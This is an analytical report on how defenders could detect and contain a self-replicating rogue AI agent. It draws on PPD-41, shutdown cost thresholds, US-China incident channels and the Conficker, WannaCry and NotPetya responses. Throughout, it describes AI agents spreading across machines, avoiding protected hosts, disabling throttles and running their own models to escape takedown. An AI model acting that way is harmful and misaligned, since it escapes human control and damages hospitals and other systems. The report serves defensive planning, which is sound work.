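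Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which President Obama signed in July 2016, divides the federal response to a significant cyber incident among three agencies. The FBI leads the investigation and the pursuit of whoever is responsible. The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, leads technical help for the victims. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. For the most serious incidents, the three agencies form a joint coordination group, and each keeps its legal powers. A 2024 presidential memorandum replaced the companion directive on protecting critical infrastructure but left this division of roles in place.

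This division of responsibilities suits an attack with a human behind it. With a rogue agent, the FBI might have nobody to pursue, and the best information might come from an AI developer, which has no particular role under the directive. Officials could then spend the first day working out whether they were dealing with a crime, a technical accident or a foreign operation. CISA would be the natural agency to lead the removal of copies, but it would have no authority over most of the machines involved.

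Within that authority, CISA can move fast by issuing emergency directives, which are binding orders to federal civilian agencies. On Sunday, 13 December 2020, it ordered them to immediately disconnect Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds, and to confirm by noon on Monday that they had. Spies had been distributing a tampered version of the program since March, so detection took about nine months, while agencies had less than a day to comply. CISA didn't have to wait for the joint coordination group that it, the FBI and the intelligence office announced on 16 December.

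On 25 September 2025, CISA gave agencies until the end of the next day to check certain Cisco firewalls for intruders and install updates. The agencies had until 30 September to disconnect models that Cisco was about to stop supporting.

Deadlines of a day or so would be adequate against a population that doubles every two days, if someone had already detected it. But CISA's emergency directives don't bind private companies, state governments or households. CISA can only urge them to follow the directives.

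### When to act on a doubtful alarm

Somebody with the power to act still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Let p be the probability that the outbreak is real, L the loss avoided by acting now instead of waiting, and c the cost of a false alarm. Acting now makes sense if

p × L > c

so the lowest probability that justifies action is c/L.

Suppose a shutdown costs $500,000 if the alarm is false, each copy eventually costs $10,000 in damage and cleanup, and better evidence will take four days to arrive. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a shutdown would stop all further growth. If the population doubles every two days, it will quadruple while defenders wait for the evidence.

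| Copies at the time of the alarm | Copies added by waiting four days | Loss avoided by acting now | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | $3 million | 17% |
| 200 | 600 | $6 million | 8.3% |
| 400 | 1,200 | $12 million | 4.2% |
| 800 | 2,400 | $24 million | 2.1% |

Each doubling halves the probability needed to justify a shutdown. The rule sets that probability slightly too high, because defenders who wait and then find a real outbreak will have to shut systems down anyway. Counting that later shutdown lowers the first figure from 17 percent to 14 percent. Faster growth also lowers the probability needed. If 100 copies double daily, four days add 1,500 copies, and the probability needed is 3.3 percent.

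The case for acting is stronger than the last row suggests. If the team waited four days, 800 copies would become 3,200. A team that removes 1,000 copies a day can shrink an outbreak only if it has fewer than 2,885 copies, so the team could no longer contain this one with its existing capacity. If an uncontained outbreak would do $1 billion of damage, a one-in-2,000 chance of that damage is enough to justify a $500,000 shutdown.

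Nobody will know p or L this precisely during an emergency, but the rule is still useful. It shows that uncertainty is not a reason to wait unless someone has also considered the harm that waiting could do.

Companies stall partly because a hosting company pays the whole cost of a false alarm, while most of the loss it could prevent would fall on other people. In the first row, if only a tenth of the $3 million loss would fall on the company, it would spend $500,000 to save $300,000. On those figures alone, it wouldn't act even if it were certain that the outbreak was real. A legal duty to report wouldn't change that calculation, but an enforceable order or a promise to cover the cost of an honest mistake would.

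### The harm of hasty shutdowns

A serious objection to acting early is that defenders who act on every alarm that just reaches the 17 percent threshold will be wrong five times out of six. At 2.1 percent, they will be wrong about 98 times in 100. Disconnecting a hospital or a payment system can itself hurt people. If officials had mistakenly suspected an AI of causing the accidental outages of November 2026 and shut systems down, they would have deliberately caused another outage.

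False alarms also make later shutdown orders less effective. If a tenth of the organizations still complying stopped after each mistaken shutdown, only 59 percent would comply after five. A shutdown would then prevent less damage, so justifying one would require a higher probability that the alarm was real.

But a shutdown is rarely the only choice, and officials can start with steps that are easy to undo. A hosting company can freeze one account while someone calls the customer. A network owner can block new outgoing connections for an hour and leave existing ones alone. In the 2025 directive, CISA told agencies that found a compromised firewall to disconnect it but leave it switched on, which preserved the evidence.

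Suppose a reversible step costs $10,000 if the alarm is false and prevents only half of the growth. For 100 copies that double every two days, the step would avoid a loss of $1.5 million, so a 0.67 percent chance of an outbreak would justify it. In the earlier base-rate example, one alert meant about a 1 percent chance of an outbreak, which is high enough to justify this step but far too low to justify the $500,000 shutdown.

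The reply is persuasive for most servers but less so for a hospital, where even an hour without records can do irreversible harm. A partial block could also let an agent know that someone has found it. For most organizations, though, it makes sense to take small steps at the first alert and use the extra time to find out whether a bigger one is necessary.

### Warning another government

An outbreak on the open Internet would soon cross borders. A government can't order the removal of copies in another country; it can only warn that country's government and ask it to act. Within the EU, NIS2 requires national authorities to inform other affected member states. The United States and China, whose companies make many of the most capable AI models, still had no working channel for such a warning in mid-November 2026.

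The US and Chinese governments first tried to discuss the risks of AI in 2024, in Switzerland. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security advisor, thought that Beijing naturally suspected a trap in any American proposal to limit a technology. Chinese officials could be just as suspicious of a warning, and may well ask for proof if Washington tells them that Chinese servers need to be disconnected at once. Talks resumed in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

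In September 2026, after President Trump hosted Xi Jinping, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House refers to "SI incidents," using Trump's preferred term "super intelligence," and Beijing refers to "AI incidents." Neither quoted passage defines an incident. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the dialogue had begun, and reported that the countries were establishing the channel. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still called the channel "proposed."

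The channel will also need staff. At 5 p.m. on a Friday in December in Washington, it is 6 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing. If nobody there reads the message until 9 a.m. on Monday, 51 hours will have passed, and a population that doubles daily will have more than quadrupled.

Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected different thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other Internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold could trigger a warning while there were still few copies, but a population that used each machine lightly might never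 reach Chan's. Triolo added that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and in the United States only states have such rules so far.

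## Removing copies: takedown, patching and automatic response

Some of the methods defenders can use don't remove any copies. Isolating a machine leaves the copy on it running but stops it from spreading, so the growth formula can treat that copy as removed until somebody reconnects the machine. Filtering blocks the messages that copies send to new machines. Patching protects machines that the copies haven't reached yet. Seizing the servers or domain names that coordinate a botnet cuts the infected machines off from whoever controls them, but leaves them infected.

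Closing an account achieves more when more copies share it. Hosting companies have ten decisions to make if 1,000 copies run on ten rented accounts, but 1,000 decisions if every copy has its own account.

Defenders have often responded to large botnets by first trying to seize control of them, because one seizure can affect millions of machines. The fight against the Conficker worm is an unusually well-documented example.

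### The race for Conficker's domains

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released an emergency patch for a Windows flaw that attackers were already exploiting. Four weeks later, the Conficker worm began spreading through the same flaw. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 of the people who fought the worm. It cites measurements from a network telescope at the research institute SRI. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour probed the telescope, little more than the usual noise from older malware. The number began to climb at 6 p.m. and reached 115,000 by nine the next morning, doubling in less than three hours on average. By late December, SRI estimated that Conficker had infected 1 to 1.5 million computers.

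Conficker's author needed a way to send these machines new instructions. Defenders could easily have blocked a fixed address, so each machine calculated a new list of 250 domain names every day and tried to contact them every three hours. The author could calculate the same list in advance, register any name on it and leave instructions there. Researchers soon worked out the calculation too, but they had to block all 250 names because the author needed only one. Defenders who registered a name could see which machines contacted it, but couldn't order them to delete the worm, because it used encryption to keep anyone but the author from taking it over.

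The security company FireEye had recently tried the same defense against another botnet, Srizbi. It registered the domains ahead of the criminals for about two weeks, then ran short of money, and the criminals regained control.

At first, individual researchers bought Conficker's domains by hand. In late January 2009, Microsoft asked Neustar, the company that runs the .biz domain, to help block names. Neustar in turn asked ICANN, the organization that coordinates the Internet's domain names, to waive its registration fees. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed. Many of the people involved met in early February at a conference in Atlanta on threats to the domain name system. On 12 February, about 12 weeks after the worm appeared, they announced the Conficker Working Group, which by then had registered every name on the worm's list for the next ten days.

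Four days after the announcement, researchers identified a new version of the worm that could receive updates without contacting a domain. Conficker C appeared later in February and was programmed to generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, spread over more than 100 countries' domains. The group had less than three weeks to win those countries' cooperation. Most registries agreed to help, though some wanted court orders and one accused ICANN of threatening it.

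Going from 250 domain names a day to 50,000 probably took Conficker's author little more than some programming. If the group had missed one name in 10,000, it would have missed one about every 40 days at 250 names a day, but five a day at 50,000. Each miss would have mattered less, because a machine running Conficker C tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so only about 1 percent of those machines would have tried a given missed name that day.

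The group made its most important mistakes in March, while it was still blocking the shorter list. It missed two or three names, mostly through human error, and more machines upgraded to Conficker C, bringing the total to nearly a million. On 1 April, as television crews waited for a disaster, the group blocked all the new domains and nothing happened. About a week later, Conficker's author sent Conficker C machines an update that they passed directly to one another. It installed a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. According to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), close to a million people bought the software.

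The blocking still worked for the millions of machines on the older versions, which had no such way to pass on updates. Nearly everyone the Rendon Group interviewed counted this as a success. But it depended on volunteers, many with full-time jobs, who had to do the work almost perfectly every day, indefinitely. By late March the volunteers' mailing list had at least 300 members and was too unwieldy for major decisions. Members complained of burnout, and some countries' registries later stopped blocking domain names for Conficker C.

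The group also had to avoid harming bystanders, since the worm's lists sometimes included names that belonged to real organizations. One of the names for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, and millions of infected computers might have overwhelmed its website if the airline hadn't redirected the address in time. The group also shut down a few legitimate websites by mistake and had to restore them.

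### Blocked but not clean

The group had much less success at cleaning machines. Microsoft released a removal tool on 11 January 2009, but a year after the worm first appeared, between five and 13 million computers still carried one of its first two versions. Members who counted cleaning among the group's goals called the effort an "absolute failure" or said they had barely touched it. Conficker switched off some antivirus programs and, in later versions, blocked access to security websites. People could also reinfect a cleaned computer by plugging in a USB stick that still carried the worm.

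The domains the group had seized pointed to servers that logged every call from an infected machine. Asghari and colleagues analyzed almost six years of these logs for 62 countries. In most countries the number of infected machines peaked around the end of 2010, then fell by a steady percentage each week. The median decline was 37 percent a year, a rate that halves the number of infections in about 77 weeks. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, even though the criminals had long since abandoned the botnet.

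This kind of removal grows with the population, but 37 percent a year is only about 0.13 percent a day. In a botnet of five million machines, that comes to more than 6,000 a day. In a population of 1,000 copies, it is about one a day. Cleaning by owners therefore removes the fewest machines early in an outbreak, when containment is still possible. To shrink a population that doubles every two days, owners would have to clean their machines about 270 times as fast. (Since some cleaned machines caught Conficker again, the true cleaning rate was higher than the decline suggests, but probably not hundreds of times higher.)

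Six of the countries had national centers that collected the addresses of infected machines and passed them to Internet providers, which were supposed to warn their customers. Conficker declined no faster in those countries than in the others. With so few centers to compare, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a large one.

Asghari and colleagues suspect that some providers ignored the warnings because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. If so, successful blocking may have made cleanup seem less urgent. But the machines were still vulnerable to other malware. About 15 percent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious botnet, also appeared in the Conficker logs.

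Repairs can go much faster when a company doesn't have to wait for its customers to act. For instance, the number of devices infected with Mirai fell after Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers. An Internet provider can do this only for equipment it manages, which in most homes doesn't include the television.

### How quickly organizations patch

Organizations with their own security staff also take weeks to patch. CISA keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches covered more than 13,000 organizations and found that they had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on that list, down from 38 percent a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. A population of rogue agents that doubles every two days would grow from one copy to almost three million in 43 days, if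 it had enough machines to infect.

Security Point Break (2026) reports that the organizations proactively fixed 63.7 million instances of vulnerabilities in 2025, about 30 percent more than the year before, but the number of instances grew by 78 percent, to 527 million. Verizon's report compares the situation to a treadmill that keeps speeding up, according to Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. His employer, Qualys, supplied the patching data and sells vulnerability management tools, so it benefits if companies worry about falling behind. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) adds that the data predates the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so the workload has probably grown since.

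In an emergency, defenders may act faster than the median for routine work. When CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect SolarWinds' Orion program in December 2020, it gave them less than a day. Disconnecting is quicker than patching because nobody has to test whether a new version breaks something else. It also gives the organization time to patch, although the organization has to manage without the machine in the meantime.

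During an outbreak, defenders need to isolate a machine, clean it, patch it, and only then reconnect it. Patching alone leaves running copies in place, and new copies can still enter a machine that has been cleaned but not patched.

### When there is nothing to seize

The Conficker Working Group could cut off millions of machines because they all contacted the same list of domains. WannaCry had no such list, but it checked a single domain that turned out to be a kill switch. A rogue agent that runs its own model doesn't depend on an outside server. If defenders cut the connections between its copies, each copy can still choose its next target by itself. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* concludes that even perfect controls at AI companies would not stop a worm like the one it describes, because that worm ran an open-weight model on the machines it had taken over.

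Defenders would also lose their means of counting copies. Machines infected with Conficker contacted the seized domains every day, which gave the group a list of infected addresses to pass on. If copies don't report to any outside address, defenders have to build that list themselves by searching networks and asking owners to check their machines. Unless they know how many copies are left, they can't tell whether removal is outpacing growth.

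A rogue population may still depend on something that defenders can shut off. In the Toronto experiment, isolating the GPU machines would have disabled the many copies that relied on them. Copies that download their weights from a public site need that site, at least until they start passing the weights to one another. Defenders might not keep this advantage for long. Within four days of the group's announcement, Conficker's author released a version that could work without the domains, and an adaptive agent might need less time.

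### Automatic brakes

Some defenses can act without waiting for a person, such as limiting how often a computer may contact unfamiliar machines. Williamson explained in *Throttling Viruses* (2002) that this hardly affects ordinary use because a computer mostly contacts the same few machines, whereas a fast worm contacts as many different machines as it can.

*Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, by Twycross and Williamson, describes such a limit, built at Hewlett-Packard Labs. The program keeps a list of the last five machines that a computer has contacted and lets connections to them through immediately. Any other connection joins a queue, and the program releases one destination from the queue each second. If 100 requests pile up, the program treats this as a sign of a worm and blocks all further connections, in effect isolating the computer.

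If a worm tries r new machines per second, the queue grows by about r − 1 requests per second, so it takes roughly

100 / (r − 1) seconds

to fill. For 20 attempts per second, this gives 5.3 seconds, and the laboratory test measured 5.44. The program stopped Nimda, a real worm from 2001, in a quarter of a second, after letting one connection through. A version for Slammer's type of message stopped that worm in 0.02 seconds.

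The throttle's mistakes cause little disruption. A program that opens many connections for a good reason usually waits only a second or two, and none of the ordinary office traffic that the researchers replayed filled the queue. Automatic isolation can be much more disruptive. If a company ran it on a million machines and each had one false alarm a year, the system would cut off about 2,700 healthy machines a day.

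The throttle protects other computers more than the one it runs on, so it needs wide adoption. In a test with 16 Windows machines, Nimda infected all of them in about 20 minutes without throttles. Putting throttles on a quarter or half of the machines barely changed that time, probably because the machines without them could still reach the whole network. With throttles on three-quarters, Nimda infected only about half of the machines in 20 minutes and still hadn't infected all of them after 70. With throttles on every machine, Nimda couldn't spread at all.

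In a large population, partial coverage should help sooner. Suppose a share f of machines automatically isolate a new copy before it can spread. If copies choose targets regardless of protection, only a fraction 1 − f of new copies make others, and the doubling time becomes 1/(1 − f) times as long. Protecting half of all machines would lengthen a two-day doubling time to four days. Protecting three-quarters would lengthen it to eight days and extend the containment window at 1,000 removals a day from 23 days to about 108. An agent that learned to avoid protected machines would be slowed less.

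A worm that tries no more than one new machine per second never fills the queue, but it has to spread slowly. At that rate, the simulated Code Red would double about every 2.3 hours instead of every 14 minutes. An AI agent that spends hours studying each target is already slower than that, so the throttle wouldn't affect it. A similar limit on how much data a computer may send to an unfamiliar machine could slow agents that copy their own weights to each new machine, but not those that download them from a well-known site.

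An agent with full control of a computer could also switch off a throttle running on it, much as Conficker disabled antivirus programs. Twycross and Williamson's throttle can instead run on a gateway between networks, where an infected machine can't directly control it.

Dividing a network into segments also slows the spread of copies, and it works against slow agents as well as fast ones. The Toronto researchers let every machine on their test network reach every other, which they describe as the worst case. If a company instead divided 1,000 machines into 50 isolated segments of 20, a copy that got into one segment could take over at most 20 machines until it found a way into another, however good it was at breaking into machines.

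The researchers' worm took about five days to reach half of the network. They note that this gives defenders more time than a conventional fast worm would, but expect the advantage to shrink as models and hardware improve. The worm also left consistent traces that monitoring software could have recognized, partly because the researchers deliberately did not teach it to hide.

### Using AI to find and repair weaknesses

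The Toronto researchers also suggest giving defenders the same abilities, so that an AI agent searches an organization's machines for weaknesses and helps fix them before a worm arrives. Searching already works at a large scale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software in roughly the first month of the project. It concluded that progress was now limited by how fast people could verify the flaws, report them and write patches.

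Repairs lagged far behind discovery. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Anthropic had reported 1,596 of the flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs by 22 May 2026 and had confirmed patches for 97, which is 6 percent of the reported flaws and less than 1 percent of those found. After the maintainers release a patch, the organizations that run the program still have to install it.

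Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* finds the low number of patches odd and criticizes Anthropic for asking readers to trust it instead of releasing details. The criticism is fair, but the May count is early. The project started on 7 April, so even the first maintainers Anthropic contacted had had only about six weeks to patch. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, notes that Anthropic didn't update its public list of reported flaws until the project was almost five months old.

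During an outbreak, using AI to repair software would help most if it shortened the whole time from finding a flaw to installing the fix. If AI only finds flaws faster, the number of known but unpatched flaws will grow, and a rogue agent can use those too. Organizations delay patches partly because they fear breaking something, so automatic patch testing might do more for containment than finding another 10,000 flaws.

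### Which methods keep up with growth

Removal by hand has a fixed capacity. Other methods can keep up with growth, but only under certain conditions.

| Method | Speed in past cases | Does it keep up as copies multiply? |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning by a response team | Depends on staff | No, capacity is fixed |
| Cleaning by owners | 37 percent a year for Conficker | Yes, but far too slowly |
| Patching by organizations | Median of 43 days for flaws under attack | Only where updates install automatically |
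| Closing accounts | Within a day of the alert at OpenAI in July 2026 | Only if many copies share an account |
| Filtering by content | Within an hour for Slammer, at many sites | Yes, while copies share a recognizable pattern |
| Seizing domains | 12 weeks to cover Conficker's daily list | Yes, while copies need the domains |
| Throttling connections | Less than six seconds in tests | Yes, against fast scanning on protected machines |

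A response can be limited by work that stays the same however many machines are infected. The work of seizing Conficker's domains depended on the number of domain names, not the number of infected machines, and its author then raised the number of names from 250 to 50,000. Patches can be installed automatically on millions of machines, but somebody has to write them first.

### A cure that spreads by itself

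A worm that removes another worm can add to defenders' capacity by copying itself, but it can also cause harm. In August 2003, while the Blaster worm was spreading through Windows computers, somebody released a worm called Welchia to remove it. Welchia entered machines through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Its author had programmed it to delete itself later. But Welchia scanned for new machines so aggressively that its traffic overloaded networks, and administrators had to remove it as well. It also changed and restarted people's computers without their permission.

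A helpful worm also starts late. Suppose 1,000 rogue copies are doubling every two days when defenders release one copy of a worm that doubles every day. The worm needs about 20 days to catch up, and by then each side has about a million machines. If the worm doubled at the same speed as the rogue agents, it would never catch up while both were growing exponentially.

Defenders can avoid this delay by using software already installed on the machines with their owners' consent, such as antivirus programs and automatic updaters. Such software can deliver a repair to millions of computers within minutes, but it can deliver a faulty one just as quickly.

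On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike automatically sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its software. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million machines had already crashed. That is an average of more than 100,000 a minute, about 50 times Code Red's peak infection rate. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. Withdrawing the file didn't repair the crashed machines, and many of them couldn't stay running long enough to receive a correction. Technicians had to fix those by hand, one at a time, so much of the repair depended on how many staff were available.

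Defenders can reduce this risk by sending an update to a small share of machines first. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 percent of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. During an outbreak, the copies would keep multiplying while defenders waited, but an hour would make little difference if they multiplied slowly. A population that doubles every two days grows by 1.5 percent in an hour. One that doubles every two hours and ten minutes, about the fastest rate suggested by Palisade's results with a 27-billion-parameter model, grows by 38 percent. A worm as fast as Slammer, which infected most of its victims within ten minutes, would reach almost all vulnerable machines within the hour.

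## WannaCry and NotPetya: what stopped them

In May and June 2017, two worms spread through the same flaw in Windows. Both appeared to be ransomware, which encrypts a machine's files and demands payment to restore them. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on 14 March, so owners of Windows machines had 59 days to install it before the first worm, WannaCry, and 105 days before the second, NotPetya. Exactly a month after the patch, according to Quartz, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that used the flaw.

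### The afternoon of 12 May

WannaCry started at about 9 a.m. British time on Friday, 12 May 2017. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old who tracked botnets for the security company Kryptos Logic, inferred this from Internet lookups of a web address that the worm contacted. He wrote his account, *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), the next day under the pen name MalwareTech.

Hutchins was on holiday that week. At around 10 a.m. he checked a platform on which British organizations share reports of attacks and saw nothing unusual. When he came home from lunch at about 2:30 p.m., the platform was full of posts about ransomware at National Health Service (NHS) sites all over the country. So many cases at once suggested that the program was spreading by itself. A fellow researcher helped him get a copy. He ran it on an isolated machine, saw that it tried to contact an address nobody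 owned, and registered it.

This was routine for Hutchins, who had registered several thousand addresses that botnets used in the previous year. Like the Conficker Working Group, he used them to log infected machines and help warn the victims. He then looked for a weakness that would let him disable the malware. With WannaCry, he expected to start by counting victims.

WannaCry contacted an unregistered web address before doing anything else, and quit if it got an answer. Hutchins thinks this was meant to make the worm harder to study. Some test machines answer every lookup, even for addresses that don't exist, so an answer would mean that the worm was probably running on a researcher's machine. Once Hutchins registered the address, it answered everyone, and new copies of the worm quit wherever they could reach it.

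His team didn't realize this for hours. An analyst at another security group asked for the sample Hutchins had just run and couldn't get it to do anything. Hutchins had no time to find out why, because his servers were close to full load. At about 6:23 p.m. he asked a colleague to check whether the worm would switch to other addresses, as Conficker had. Five minutes later the colleague reported that registering the address had set off the encryption. Hutchins then saw a post in which Darien Huss, of the security company Proofpoint, claimed the opposite. He ran the worm again and nothing happened. He blocked its access to the address, ran it once more, and it encrypted his test machine.

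The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, gives the times at which the health service responded.

| British time, 12 May | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 a.m. | First lookups of the address |
| Late morning | First NHS organizations report problems |
| 1:06 p.m. | NHS England's emergency team hears of the attack |
| After 2:30 p.m. | Hutchins registers the address |
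| 4 p.m. | NHS England declares a major incident |
| After 6:23 p.m. | Hutchins's team works out what the registration did |
| 6:45 p.m. | NHS England decides that it will lead the response |
| Midnight | Deadline for NHS organizations to confirm that they have installed the patch |

Hutchins probably registered the kill switch's address six to seven hours after the worm started. The National Audit Office says that a researcher activated the kill switch in the evening, which is when people understood what registering the address had done. If WannaCry began on one machine and had infected 200,000 by the time the address was registered, it doubled every 20 to 24 minutes on average, about as fast as Code Red. At that speed, defenders who could clean 1,000 machines a day would have had to start within two hours to stop it. NHS England's emergency team first heard of the attack more than four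 hours after it began.

The average is rough because the worm may have started on many machines and slowed down later. But if it was still growing at that rate in the afternoon, registering the address an hour earlier would have cut the number of encrypted machines by more than four-fifths.

### What the registration did and didn't stop

After the registration, copies that reached new machines quit before encrypting anything or looking for further victims. Copies already running kept attacking other machines for up to 24 hours, but the new copies they made quit at once. The registration couldn't help people whose files WannaCry had already encrypted.

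It also protected only machines that could reach the address. On a machine without Internet access, the worm got no answer and encrypted the files as before. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), published two weeks after the outbreak, adds that some Internet providers and firewall operators may have blocked the address, presumably because they thought it belonged to the criminals. Doing so would have put their own users at greater risk.

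The registration also did not repair the flaw in Windows, so WannaCry kept spreading. Kryptos Logic estimates that it disrupted a few hundred thousand machines before the registration and entered another two to three million in the following two weeks without encrypting them. One organization had no infections in the first three days and one on 18 May. By 25 May, its network had contacted the address almost 150,000 times, which Kryptos Logic takes to mean that at least 15,000 machines were infected. The organization may not have noticed, because nothing visible happened. As with Conficker, blocking the harm seems to have made the clean-up look less urgent.

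*WannaCry* (December 2017), a second report by Kryptos Logic, counts about 900 million contacts with the address in seven months. It argues that without the kill switch, the damage could easily have reached tens of billions of dollars. The company had an interest in a high figure, and one machine can contact the address many times. But even if the company overestimated the number of machines tenfold, registering the address would have protected at least 200,000 of them in two weeks.

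### Keeping the switch on

Defenders now depended on a single address, because new copies would start encrypting again if it went offline. Within days, somebody used a Mirai botnet to flood it with traffic. Hutchins and his colleague Jamie Hankins had to keep the servers running through that attack and several others, at first with almost no sleep. Amazon and Cloudflare later provided free capacity.

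Police also seized two of the researchers' servers from a data center in France, amid confusion over whether the address was helping to spread the worm, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Pixel Envy's *WannaCry, Two Years Later*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had been trying to prevent this kind of mistake by telling others that the servers were legitimate.

About a day after the outbreak began, new versions of WannaCry appeared that checked different addresses. Researchers registered those addresses immediately, and the new versions hardly spread. On 14 May, researchers found a version that skipped the check. It could have restarted the outbreak, but its file-encrypting code was damaged.

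That version and its relatives eventually became the most common forms of the worm. *WannaCry Aftershock*, Mackenzie's study for the security company Sophos, examined 5.1 million attacks that Sophos's software blocked in the last three months of 2018. The attacks involved 12,481 different files, and the original WannaCry appeared only 40 times. Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of the files, which accounted for almost 98 percent of the attacks. All 2,725 bypassed the kill switch, and none had a working encryption component.

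Whoever made these versions had edited the finished program by hand, which suggests that they hadn't written the original. Removing the check was a small change, so anyone with basic skills could have released a version that ignored the address and encrypted files. Apparently nobody did so on a large scale. The damaged versions also offered some protection, because the original worm skips machines that already carry a copy.

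The original hadn't disappeared, however. According to Hankins, the address prevented about 60 million activations of the ransomware in June 2019 alone. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) reports that anyone who connects a new server to the Internet and watches the incoming traffic will still see WannaCry. Hutchins now says his intervention stopped the ransomware but not the worm.

### The health service

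WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, which run hospitals and other services. It infected 34 of them and locked staff out of their devices. The other 46 reported disruption but no infection, although some had a few infected machines. Many had shut down their e-mail and other systems because no central advice reached them in time, and others had lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. Precautions and shared systems therefore disrupted more trusts than the worm itself. Shutting down was reasonable for a hospital that knew only that its neighbors were losing access to their computers, but earlier advice could have prevented some of the shutdowns.

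NHS England estimated that hospitals canceled more than 19,000 appointments. At least 139 patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer had their appointments canceled. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. Nobody reported any harm to patients.

NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, had sent trusts alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking them to install Microsoft's patch. But it couldn't order them to install it, and the Department of Health had no formal way to find out whether they had. NHS Digital had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and all of them had failed.

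Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available. Many people blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, but when Kryptos Logic tested the worm on XP, the machines usually crashed before it could install itself. Even trusts that couldn't patch could have kept WannaCry out with the right firewall settings.

The Department of Health had written a plan for responding to a cyberattack but hadn't tested it with local organizations. When the attack came, some called NHS England, some called NHS Digital, and others called the police. NHS England took more than five and a half hours from the first notification to decide that it would lead the response. By then, the web address Hutchins had registered had been stopping new copies for some time. E-mail was down at many trusts, so staff exchanged information over WhatsApp on their own phones, which worked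 well although it wasn't an official channel. NHS England's IT team had nobody on call, and its members came in voluntarily.

The health service did better where it had experience. It treated the attack as a major incident under the procedures it already used for other emergencies, and 20 of the 25 infected acute hospital trusts kept treating emergency patients throughout the weekend. The timing also helped, because most family doctors' practices close at weekends and staff had two days to prepare for Monday. By Sunday evening, 44 percent of practices had the necessary patches.

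### NotPetya, 27 June 2017

NotPetya appeared on a Tuesday, the day before a public holiday in Ukraine. The attackers, whom the American and British governments later identified as the Russian military, had taken control of the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. Around midday in Kyiv, customers' computers began receiving the worm through what looked like an ordinary update. The attackers had been tampering with updates since April, more than two months earlier.

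Within a company's network, NotPetya spread through the flaw WannaCry had used and by a second method that worked on patched machines. It brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. If the worm had to take over 1,000 machines to do that, it doubled about every 4.5 seconds, nearly twice as fast as Slammer.

Researchers first mistook NotPetya for Petya, a ransomware family known since 2016, because it resembled Petya and displayed a similar ransom note. Within about two days, analysts concluded that it was a weapon disguised as ransomware. Victims who paid couldn't get their files back, because the program didn't keep the information needed to restore them. The mistake may have led some victims to waste money on ransom, but it probably made little difference to the spread, because companies needed to disconnect their machines in either case and most had only minutes to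 do it.

That evening Amit Serper, a researcher at the security company Cybereason, found something like a kill switch. Before encrypting a machine, NotPetya checked for a file with a particular name and quit if the file was there. Administrators could protect a machine by creating an empty file with that name, known as a vaccine. The vaccine protected only the machine it was on, and only if it was there before the worm arrived, whereas WannaCry's address had protected new victims worldwide at once. By that evening, NotPetya had already spread through most of the networks it would ever reach.

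NotPetya's design and delivery did more than any defender to limit its reach. Unlike WannaCry, it didn't search the open Internet for victims. It started with M.E.Doc's customers and looked for more machines only on networks that an infected machine was connected to. It reached more than 60 other countries mainly because multinational companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their networks.

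NotPetya also destroyed the machines it needed to keep spreading. Each copy had between ten minutes and an hour to spread before it restarted its machine and locked the disk. The attackers stopped sending the worm through M.E.Doc after a few hours. Ukrainian police seized the company's servers on 4 July, days after the attack had ended, though the seizure may have prevented another one.

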